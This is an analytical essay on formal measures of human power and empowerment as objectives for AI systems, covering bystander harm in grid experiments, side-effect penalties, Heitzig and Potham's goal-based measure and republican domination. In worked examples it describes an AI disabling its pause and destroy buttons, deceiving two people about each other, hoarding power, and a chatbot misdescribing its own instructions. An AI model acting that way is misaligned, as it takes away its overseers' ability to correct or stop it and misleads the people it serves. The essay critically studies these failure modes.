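A person can have great influence over things she does not care about. Klyubin and colleagues themselves noted that an agent able to make a flash in the dark gains empowerment if it can see the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to reach goals, and build their own measure from goals instead.

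*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how badly maximising empowerment can mislead an assistant. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either let her reach any one of the goals, or block them all and give her a board of seven switches. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, so she has 8 choices at each of the three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant leaves the goals open, she can choose which one to reach and when, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the switches and blocks all of her goals.

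Counting only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues do, rather than whole histories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, does not help. The board still scores higher, with 64 final patterns, or 6 bits, while the goals give 5 final states, or about 2.3 bits. The same problem arises in Seizure. If the AI takes the woman's tools but installs three lamps that she can turn on and off, she can choose among 2 designs and 8 lamp patterns. These make 16 combinations, so her empowerment is 4 bits, higher than in Tool.

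One reply is to count only the effects that matter. The test cases do this by listing only eight designs, which is why their scores look sensible. But, as with POWER, drawing up the list requires some knowledge of what the person cares about, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

A better reply uses effective empowerment. Someone who wants one of the four goals has no use for the switches, so her actions on the board carry no information. If the goals work and each is equally likely to be hers, her actions carry 2 bits. Myers and colleagues similarly say that their method helps people reach the states they want, rather than all states.

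This reply fails if the AI mixes up the results. Suppose a person has two possible goals and her request for either one succeeds nine times in ten, so her actions carry 0.9 bits. If the AI swaps the two results, her actions still carry 0.9 bits, but her success rate falls from 90% to zero. In Revocable service, an AI that always made the next design on the list would leave her with 3 bits but never give her what she asked for.

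She could get around a fixed swap by learning it and asking for design 4 when she wanted design 5. Her 3 bits would then fairly describe what she could do. The problem is more serious for decisions people make once, with no chance to learn how the AI responds.

Empowerment is better evidence of lost options than of gained ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who can reach any of N separate goals with certainty has at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. The fall to 1 bit in Seizure therefore shows that the woman can no longer be sure of reaching more than two designs, whatever she wants, but a rise to 3 bits does not show that she can be sure of reaching eight.

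The best situation often depends on which measure is used, even without useless switches or swapped results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. The same state scored highest on both measures in 58% of the environments. When they compared goal revelation with a score based on reaching goals, the top state was the same in only 42%.

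Reaching a goal can also use up options. The furniture maker has eight possible outcomes before she starts her chair and no choice left once she finishes it, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment may have a reason to stop her finishing. The hovering copilot in Lunar Lander did something similar. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on vacation. A longer time horizon can help the furniture maker, since selling the chair pays for timber for the next one. It may not help the family, who knowingly accepted fewer options for years.

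## Helping a user at a bystander's expense

The assistants in the last section each served one person, and their objectives left out everyone else. But other people often share that person's space, tools or information. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten, which empowers people who want information about themselves erased, at the expense of people who want to publish it or search for it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes families who share an assistant. Parents could read their children's conversations with it, which left the children with less control over how they used it.

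### Measuring the bystander's loss

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to plan their work, even though the assistant is not trying to hinder them and may have no information about them.

To measure such a loss, Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about what happens later. They add it up over time for the bystander:

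J(assistant) = average of [E₀ + γE₁ + γ²E₂ + …],

where E₀ is the bystander's effective empowerment at the start, E₁ one step later, and so on. They then compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment:

bystander disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant).

A positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant. Suppose the neighbour in the Bystander case has 2 bits at every step with the reference assistant and 1 bit with the trained one. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 20 and 10, so the disempowerment is 10.

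### What the theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues define a *local trade-off action* as one that helps the user at the bystander's expense. If the assistant takes this action and then follows its trained policy, the user's total future empowerment is at least δ_U higher, and the bystander's at least δ_B lower, than with the reference assistant from the same state. Both δ_U and δ_B must be positive.

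Their theorem says that enough of these actions imply disempowerment. Let η (eta) be how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-off actions than the reference assistant would in the same states, added up over time with discounting. Let ε (epsilon) be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does. The bystander is disempowered if

η × δ_B > ε.

For example, if η is 4 and the bystander loses at least half a bit in each trade-off, the total loss is at least 2 bits, so the theorem applies if the gains elsewhere are less than 2 bits.

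The assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. The theorem assumes that the bystander's gains are limited and that the losses exceed that limit. The trade-offs are also less local than their name suggests, because the definition compares the whole future under each assistant. If the trained assistant always begins with a trade-off action, the bystander's total is lower by at least δ_B from the start, which is what the theorem was meant to prove.

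Adding up these losses can also count the same loss several times. Suppose the bystander will lose 1 bit at the tenth step unless the assistant changes course, which the reference assistant would do at any of the ten steps. With little discounting, each step counts as a trade-off that costs 1 bit, so the formula gives a loss of about 10 bits although the real loss is only 1. If the bystander had gained 5 bits earlier, the inequality would hold even though the bystander came out ahead. The theorem therefore needs a stricter reading of "gains elsewhere" than its wording suggests.

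The theorem also doesn't show that an assistant trained to help the user will choose trade-off actions. Whether it does depends on the environment, for instance on whether the assistant can block a narrow passage. Yang and colleagues study this experimentally.

### The grid experiments

The Disempower-Grid test suite consists of small grids with walls, movable boxes and three simulated agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Neither reward depends on the other. The user and the bystander follow fixed route-planning rules, and only the assistant learns.

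Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids and tested four levels of assistant capability. A less capable assistant has to move next to a box to shift it, while a more capable one has no body and can move any box on the grid. The most capable can also freeze the bystander for a few steps. Of the two objectives they used, empowerment maximisation rewards the assistant for the user's effective empowerment, and goal inference rewards it for making the user likely to reach its current goal.

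Assistants that could freeze the bystander produced both the highest rate of disempowerment, 96% of layouts under goal inference, and the lowest, 27% under empowerment maximisation. The assistant's objective therefore mattered more than its abilities.

A likely explanation is that freezing the bystander does more to help the user reach a goal than to increase the user's empowerment. If the user is heading for a particular square, a bystander who cannot move is less likely to get in the way. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment gains more by clearing space around the user, which may also help the bystander. The comparison with a random assistant may also lower the 27% figure. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so by chance, which reduces the reference score. A trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone can then appear to have empowered the bystander.

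An assistant trained only to maximise the user's empowerment can still learn to freeze the bystander. An earlier version of the paper describes a hand-designed layout in which the assistant did this more often as training went on.

An assistant in these grids can harm a bystander by pushing a box into the bystander's way, standing in a passage, freezing the bystander or failing to act. In another hand-designed layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box that then blocked the bystander's hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without touching the box. It could also pull the box back afterwards, but never did because its objective gave it no reason to.

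An assistant can harm a bystander by omission even if it did not create the obstacle. An assistant that acts at random will occasionally move a box out of the bystander's way. One that attends only to the user may never do this, so it can score worse than the random assistant without going near the bystander.

Limiting the assistant's abilities did not reliably solve the problem. In the hand-designed layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

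These rates are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The layout generator uses boxes to trap the user at the start and puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose. The simulated bystander also never adapts, whereas a real person might complain or find another way round.

The estimate of empowerment is also cruder than the definition. The software has an agent take each possible first action, then moves everyone at random and records where the agent ends up. The trained assistant's policy therefore affects the score only through the situations it has already created. Suppose an assistant is waiting to block whichever door the bystander chooses. By the definition, the bystander has already lost empowerment, but the estimate doesn't reflect the loss until the assistant has moved.

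### Worse off than what?

The result also depends on the choice of reference assistant. Suppose the neighbour can make four designs alone and could make all eight with the tools in a locked store. The user's AI could unlock the store but never does, so the neighbour has 2 bits of empowerment. The table compares this with three baselines.

| Baseline | Neighbour's empowerment at the baseline (bits) | Change with the user's AI |
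|---|---|---|
| No assistant, and the store stays locked | 2 | 0 |
| A random assistant, which unlocks the store half the time | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The neighbour's rightful share, if the store belongs to the whole street | 3 | −1 |

If the random assistant instead took half the neighbour's tools half the time, the baseline would be 1.5 bits, and the user's AI would appear to have empowered the neighbour by doing nothing. Comparing against a random assistant is a convenient way to see what training changed, but nobody would choose to have one for any other reason, so being worse off than with one is a weak ground for complaint.

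Research on harm has the same problem. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action or policy, which the analyst has to choose. The natural default might be a placebo for a drug, or standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, treat many disputes about harm as disputes about the default. In one example, an AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses a patient's brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Under their definition, a failure to act can also count as harm, as when someone promises to water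 a neighbour's plants and doesn't.

Using no assistant as the baseline can make harmful behaviour look acceptable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an AI that is driving a car on a highway. Almost anything the AI does to its passengers is better than a crash. Similarly, if people have come to rely on an AI to run their water supply, even very poor treatment would look like a benefit compared with a sudden shutdown.

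Using rightful shares as the baseline avoids this but requires a moral judgement. If the neighbour in the Bystander case had lost designs only because the user took back borrowed timber, the neighbour would have less power than before but would have lost nothing that was rightfully theirs.

Philosophers writing about coercion have long debated which baseline to use. Robert Nozick's example is an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something in return. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer holds that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. This seems right for AI as well. We can test whether training made an assistant more harmful by comparing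 it with an untrained one, but to decide whether the assistant wronged the neighbour, we need to know what the neighbour was entitled to.

Whatever the baseline, subtracting one average from another can hide harm. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of those killed by the second would have survived without it. Similarly, an assistant that frees a bystander in half of its runs and traps them in the other half could have a disempowerment score of zero. Richens and colleagues avoid this by adding up harms and benefits separately, which lets a designer give harm more weight.

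### Why side-effect measures can miss the loss

Earlier research on side effects, the unintended changes an AI makes while doing its task, also compared an AI's behaviour with a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for making states harder to reach:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(now; s)).

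R(x; s) measures how easily the AI can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the AI is already in s, and it decreases with each step the AI needs to get there.

Their experiments show how a poor baseline can lead an AI to interfere with people. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the AI takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can no longer be reached once the customer eats it.

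Using inaction as the baseline solves this but creates another problem. An AI rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the AI had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. But an assistant that has borrowed a neighbour's tool then has no reason to return it, because keeping it changes nothing from one step to the next.

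Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the AI a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

attainable utility penalty = sum over the extra goals of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|.

The penalty covers increases as well as decreases in the AI's ability to pursue other goals because the designers also want to discourage the AI from avoiding shutdown, which would increase that ability.

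Both penalties measure what the AI can do, so they can miss what happens to other people. Suppose an AI locks the neighbour's workshop and keeps the key. The neighbour can't make anything, but both penalties are small because the AI can unlock the door at any time and so can still reach every state.

They also fail to distinguish Tool from Seizure. If we count only the AI's own project, the relative reachability penalty is zero in both because the AI loses nothing. The attainable utility penalty is also the same in both, with an average change of 0.089 for independent uniform rewards, so it would discourage building shared equipment as much as seizing the woman's tools.

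Measuring reachability for the bystander would detect the locked workshop, but Yang and colleagues argue that it would still miss some losses of influence. A state can remain reachable because other agents bring it about. If the user's AI decides which design comes out of the neighbour's workshop each day, all eight designs may still appear over time, but the neighbour's choices make no difference, so the neighbour's effective empowerment would fall to zero.

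Empowerment, too, can miss a loss, because it doesn't change when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an AI destroys a vase and puts something else in its place, empowerment might not change. In Menu control, swapping the woman's four designs for the other four leaves her empowerment at 2 bits, but relative reachability computed for her would reflect the loss. A test for harm to bystanders would therefore work better with both measures.

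### Including the bystander in the objective

Designers can make the assistant take other people into account, instead of only measuring the harm. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' expected rewards, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to an AI's own reward. In one experiment, an agent that learns and an agent that follows fixed rules each need the same key to build a box.

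| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key takes 1 point from the first agent and saves the second 90, so even a small weight is enough. Preventing much of the harm to bystanders may require a similarly small sacrifice, as it did in the blocked hallway.

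Other cases involve real conflicts. In another example, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a large weight to an agent who hates people walking through its garden. The AI builds a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. The method also requires estimates of what the other agents value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic ones.

Yang and colleagues avoid that requirement by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's:

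joint objective = user's empowerment + bystander's empowerment.

They tested this on 110 variations of one layout, changing only the positions of the goals and of a key that agents needed. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with a box.

The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The gains were small, and an earlier version of the paper reports them as about 2% above the level with a random assistant. That version's appendix lists 51 layouts with gains and 55 without, which would make the share 48%. Either way, the joint objective largely prevented the harm, but the test covers only one arrangement of walls and boxes.

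The user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to the user alone, while the bystander earned more. Both still did better than with a random assistant in the one layout for which Yang and colleagues report that comparison. They leave open whether an assistant should accept this loss to its user.

The joint objective also gets harder to compute as the number of bystanders grows, since the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. A simple sum still lets one person's gain offset another's loss. In the Bystander case, the total is 4 bits before and after, so the assistant has no reason to spare the neighbour unless the objective gives more weight to the person with fewer options.

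## A goal-based measure of human power across many people

An objective can protect people like the neighbour in Bystander by giving more weight to those with less power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such an objective and replaces empowerment with a measure of how well people can reach goals. Heitzig and Potham revised and extended the proposal in August 2026.

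An AI with this objective relies on a model of the world, a list of goals each person might have, and a prediction of how the person would act given each goal. It doesn't try to work out which goals people actually have, because goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

### Reaching one goal

A goal here is a condition the world might satisfy, such as "design 3 is finished". A person's *capability* for a goal, C, is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if she can no longer reach it. Otherwise,

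C = γ × average of C one step later.

The average covers everything that might happen if she pursues that goal and the AI follows its own policy. C is therefore the probability that she reaches the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.99 and she has a 90% chance of finishing design 3 in exactly three steps, C is about 0.87.

Heitzig and Potham try to derive each formula from axioms, but at this step the axioms only partly determine the formula. The axioms require, for instance, that C is zero only for goals she has no chance of reaching, and that the current value of C depends only on the values it might take one step later. Many formulas meet these requirements, including some that transform the values of C before averaging them. Heitzig and Potham consider stricter axioms hard to defend and find it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice", so they use the simplest formula that satisfies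 the axioms.

### One person's power

*Individual power* combines her capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ [C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …].

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If a person can reach k goals with certainty and cannot reach any others, I equals log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment.

The axioms determine much more of the formula here. The labels on the goals must not matter, and adding a goal she cannot reach must change nothing. If she is equally capable of some goal in two situations, that goal must not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions imply that I depends on a sum with one term per goal. Delaying all goals equally must not change any ranking, which makes each term a power of C. The power values of two unconnected situations must add up, which gives the logarithm. Moving some capability from a goal she is less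 likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach must raise her power, which makes ζ greater than 1.

The exact value of ζ remains a choice, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With eight possible designs, ζ = 2 gives 3 bits if she can pick any of them, 0 bits if the same design always results, and −3 bits if the design is random whatever she does. They find it fitting that full control and complete randomness are equally far from zero.

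This measure corrects the fault in empowerment shown by the swapped-results example. In that example, requests for two goals each succeeded nine times in ten. If the AI swaps the results and the person keeps making the same requests, her individual power falls from about 0.7 bits to about −5.6 bits.

The preference for reliability can also favour an AI that takes decisions away from people. Suppose the woman's workshop is so unreliable that she gets the design she attempts only 30% of the time, and otherwise gets one of the other seven at random. Her power is log₂ (8 × 0.3²), or about −0.5 bits. If an AI takes over and makes design 5 every time, her power rises to 0, although her chance of getting the design she wants falls from 30% to one in eight on average. A ζ close enough to 1 would reverse this ranking, but for any ζ above 1, the same problem occurs at some level of unreliability.

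### Many people

The next step combines everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ [2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …],

with one term for each person. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much weight goes to people with little power. With ξ = 1, each term is 1 divided by the number of goals the person can effectively reach, so someone with few options contributes a large term and pulls P down.

In the Bystander case, the user and the neighbour each start with four designs. Each contributes a term of 1/4, and the terms add up to 1/2, so P is 1. Afterwards the user has eight designs and the neighbour has two. The terms are then 1/8 and 1/2, which add up to 5/8, so P falls to 0.678. The plain sum of bits used in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* stays at 4.

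In this example, no gain for the user could make up for the neighbour's loss. The neighbour's term alone is now 1/2, equal to the sum of both terms at the start, so P would stay below 1 even if the user could reach a million designs. A gain for the user can make up for a smaller loss. If the neighbour went from four designs to three, P would rise as long as the user could reach more than six.

The axioms for this step resemble those for individual power, with some additions. Everyone counts equally, and adding a person with unlimited power does not change P. The formula above then follows from requiring either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, or that some losses are too large for any gain by an equally powerful person to offset.

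The axioms do not fix ξ. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that no gain to one person who already has at least two options could justify taking away another person's last choice between two options. But the combined gains of several people can still justify it. Suppose three people each have two options. If two of them go to eight options and the third is left with one, the sum of the terms falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so P rises. The 2026 version proves the general rule that the gains of k other people, each starting with two options, cannot justify the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the gains of a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

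With ξ = 1, the formula also allows the kind of reform that Read wanted a measure of power to permit. If someone who can reach 1,000 goals loses half of them, the sum rises by only 0.001, whereas it falls by 0.05 if someone else goes from four goals to five. But P doesn't depend on how people got their power. If the neighbour lost designs because the user took back borrowed timber, P would fall as much as if the user had stolen the timber.

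### Time and uncertainty

The full objective adds up P over time and averages over what might happen:

L = −log₂ of the average of [2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …]^ρ.

P₀ is everyone's combined power now, P₁ is their combined power one step later, and so on. γ is the AI's discount factor, which can differ from the one in C. The parameters η (eta) and ρ (rho) set how strongly the AI avoids power that is uneven over time and power that is uncertain.

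For both time and uncertainty, the axioms allow formulas that ignore, favour or penalise unevenness. Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that penalise it because they want the AI to keep power steady and reduce uncertainty. Suppose one person has an equal chance of having 3 bits or 1 bit of power at a single moment. With all the parameters at 1, L is about 1.68, so the AI would prefer her to have 2 bits for certain.

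The AI maximises L "softly". It takes actions more often when it expects a higher L from them, but it doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect that their formulas leave out some aspects of power, and that a strict maximiser could drive those aspects to bad extremes.

### The measure in the test cases

The table treats the eight designs as the woman's possible goals and ignores delay.

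| Case | Individual power (bits) | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one person | 2 | 2 |
| Tool | 3 | 3 |
| Seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Revocable service, if the AI is obedient | 3 | 3 |
| Menu control | 2 | 2 |
| Changed wants | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline, user and neighbour | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| Bystander | 3 and 1 | 0.678 |

An AI maximising P would share equipment in Tool and leave her tools alone in Seizure. P counts only human power, so the AI's own gain would give it no reason to take them.

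In Revocable service, she scores as high as in Tool because the AI calculates her chances using its own planned policy. If it plans to obey, it counts her as able to reach all eight designs. If it obeys with probability p and otherwise makes one of the eight at random, her power with ζ = 2 is above the baseline when p is more than about 0.67. This threshold is even lower than those for POWER (0.77) and empowerment (0.84).

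Letting the AI choose the menu doesn't lower her score in Menu control, which stays at 2 bits because any four designs count the same as any other four. The score does depend on whether she knows the menu in advance. If each design has an even chance of being on it, her power is log₂ (8 × 0.5²), or 1 bit, until the AI reveals its choice, and 2 bits afterwards.

Changed wants scores 3 because each C describes how well she would do *if* she pursued that goal, and the formula doesn't include which goal she actually pursues. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately because they want an AI that can help without knowing people's goals. They suggest a compromise in which the AI learns what people want and gives those goals more weight. But the score would then depend on her wants, and an AI that could influence them might raise it by steering her towards easy goals.

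The results also depend on the list of goals. If design 2 comes in forty colours and each is a separate goal, Seizure lowers her power only from 5.43 to 5.36 bits. To avoid choosing a list, Heitzig and Potham consider making every state of the world a possible goal. The board of seven switches would then again score higher than letting the person reach her real goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI with such an objective can exploit the choice of goals, and they do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

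### How such an AI would behave

Most of the evidence about behaviour comes from small worked examples. The one experiment used a simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from the goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told the goal. This is the kind of help in Tool, since the person can then walk through alone. But the grid had only one person, so the experiment did not test whether the AI treats several people fairly.

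**Menu size.** An AI that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible. With individual power, a menu can be too long because people make mistakes. Suppose a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. The best number of options is then

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If β = 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given alternative. With ζ = 2, the AI would offer her about 19 options, and she would get the one she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 87% from a menu of four. With ζ = 3, the AI would offer about ten, and she would succeed about 70% of the time.

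The same formula could lead to Menu control. If the AI judges that the woman is only five times as likely to pick the design she wants as any other given design, a menu of four designs scores highest. The AI would then have a reason to withhold four of the eight designs, and the measure would not determine which four.

Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. The AI can ask her to confirm before it acts, and if her answers differ, she starts again. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, her capability for each goal is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the AI would ask once. The 2025 version had the AI ask twice because it counted only the delay from failed rounds. The AI eventually obeys, because otherwise she could reach neither goal.

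**Commitments.** In another example, a person faces two unlabelled buttons, and the AI can do A or B. If she doesn't know how the AI will respond to each button, she can do no better than guess, and her power is −1 bit. If the AI always does A, her power is 0 bits. If it commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, and tells her which is which, her power is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one fully rational person, an AI that can make binding commitments does at least as well by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway.

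This result depends on how the AI models the person. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that the person expects the worst from any action the AI hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham adopt this assumption to encourage commitments and do not present it as realistic.

**Pause and destroy buttons.** The AI can also decide whether a person has a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Having a button adds to her options, but using it deprives her of the AI's help. In the main example, that help raises the number of goals she can effectively reach from 90 to 100. The AI keeps the pause button working if it expects her to pause it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. It usually disables the destroy button, because using it would end the AI's help permanently. In this example, it would leave that button working only if it put the chance of her using it below about 0.1% per step.

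Under the same formula, a more helpful AI tolerates less interruption. If its help raised the number of goals she could reach from 50 to 100, it would also disable the pause button when it expected her to pause it more than about 1% of the time. The 2025 version was more reassuring. At that rate, the AI would disable both buttons only if she could reach no more than about one goal without it, compared with about 49 under the revised formula.

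The AI may also withhold options to protect a person. In a 2025 example, a person can reach 100 goals, and the AI can give her a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. The pill adds to her options, but the AI would provide it only if it estimated the chance of her taking it at below about one in a million at each step.

**False beliefs.** Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might mislead people about each other. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate:

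| | Chance that the first reaches their goal | Chance that the second reaches theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best by cooperating only if the other won't. With correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. If the AI convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from about −3.3 to −1.8, so the AI has a reason to deceive them.

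Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. They also argue that such side effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power by this measure. This assumes the measure captures everything that matters about power, which is the point in dispute. In this case, both people are more likely to reach their goals, but neither knows what situation they are choosing in.

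### When the AI gains more than the people it helps

The AI can also end up with more power than the people it serves. In the 2025 version's example, it opens a series of boxes containing switches, each controlling a different part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have readable labels. The AI hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches, four of them with readable labels, then after three boxes the person has 12 switches, which can be set in about 4,000 ways, and the AI has 18, which can be set in about 260,000.

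In the basic example, the AI never uses its switches. It would flip them if it had to do so to reach the next box. If some switches could destroy the world, soft maximisation would become dangerous, since an AI that doesn't always take the best action might flip one of those by mistake. The AI would stop opening boxes once that risk outweighed the gain in human power, although it might still open another box by mistake.

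Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is a problem. It is not one if only the person's own power matters, regardless of how it compares with the AI's. The person with 12 switches can do more than before, and the AI took none of them from her. Forbidding the AI to gain power would have left her with nothing.

The main objection is that a person's power may depend on what the AI does with its share of power. Bales argues that AI systems that controlled crucial military and economic systems could plausibly dominate people even if they never used that control. He acknowledges that some would not count such unused power as disempowerment, and that AI systems might create institutions to restrain themselves. Oberman, who considers Heitzig and Potham's measures the closest to his own, counts an AI's destructive capacity as power.

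The objection is strong here because P does not include the AI's power over people. P is the same for an AI that could take back all 12 switches but plans not to as for one that couldn't. The forecast that she will keep them is only as reliable as the AI's model of itself. An AI that has disabled its destroy button can also keep its power more easily.

One response is to use the measure as a limit instead of a goal. The AI would pursue some other task but avoid any action that it expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. This rules out the Bystander case, where P falls, and gives the AI no reason to keep opening boxes just to raise P. But the other task might still give the AI reasons to gain power, and the limit, like the goal, would not include that power.

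In online comments, Heitzig describes a design along these lines. A fixed algorithm first removes any action with more than a small probability of reducing aggregate human power, and other criteria then decide among the rest. He doubts that anyone can verify the safety of a system that has learned how to make decisions. His chatbot, which runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, has instructions to increase human empowerment but not to maximise it, yet it often tells people that it tries to maximise empowerment.

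Another response is to make the AI plan for its own failure. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could assume that, at each step, it has a small chance of breaking down or of turning into an agent that tries to reduce human power. An AI that thought it might turn hostile would have a reason to limit what its future self could control.

Assuming the AI might break down makes a large difference in Revocable service. Suppose a breakdown would leave the woman unable to make anything, and so with 0 bits for good. With γ at 0.99 and η, ξ and ρ at 1, the AI would accept her tools only if it put the chance of a breakdown below about 1 in 600 per step. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a chance above 1 − γ, which is 1 in 100 here, so the AI would leave her tools with her.

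## Power that can be taken back

In Revocable service, the woman has given up her tools and can have any of the eight designs as long as the AI obeys. POWER, empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure all score this as highly as Tool, unless the calculation includes a chance that the AI will fail her. Republican political theorists, in the tradition named after the Roman republic, would say that she has lost something even if the AI never fails her.

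### The kindly master

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Pettit (2026) traces this idea to Roman law. A slave depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*, and remained a slave however much the master allowed. In Pettit's account, a person suffers *domination* in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics might let her say what she likes at election time. She would still be speaking only with the employer's permission. Freedom as *non-domination* requires that nobody have such power over her.

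The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. Republicans say that he is better off but no freer, whereas if freedom meant only the absence of interference, getting better at pleasing his master would make him freer. For republicans, he becomes freer only if someone curbs the master's power or reduces the slave's dependence on him. The woman would be in a similar position if she learned to phrase her requests so that the AI rarely refused.

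A person can interfere with someone's choices without dominating them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend restricts the man's choices, but on the man's terms. If the friend held on to the key out of concern for the man's health, the friend would dominate him. The friend's good intentions would not prevent this, because the check on the friend has to come from outside or leave the friend unable to interfere, as a phobia would.

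By this standard, an AI trained to be benevolent still dominates the woman if only its benevolence prevents it from imposing a design. Training might conceivably make an AI unable to impose one, much as a phobia makes some people unable to touch a spider. But she could not tell from a long record of obedience whether her AI was unable to impose a design or only unwilling.

One could object that an AI has no will for her to depend on. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone for this reason, and that using them in place of officials could reduce domination. They add that an algorithm may transmit its creators' will, so customers must be able to challenge a bank's lending decisions. Under Pettit's own fairly undemanding test, a system is an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change,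 guided by its representation of those circumstances. An AI that plans and builds furniture to order would seem to pass, and the company running it certainly would.

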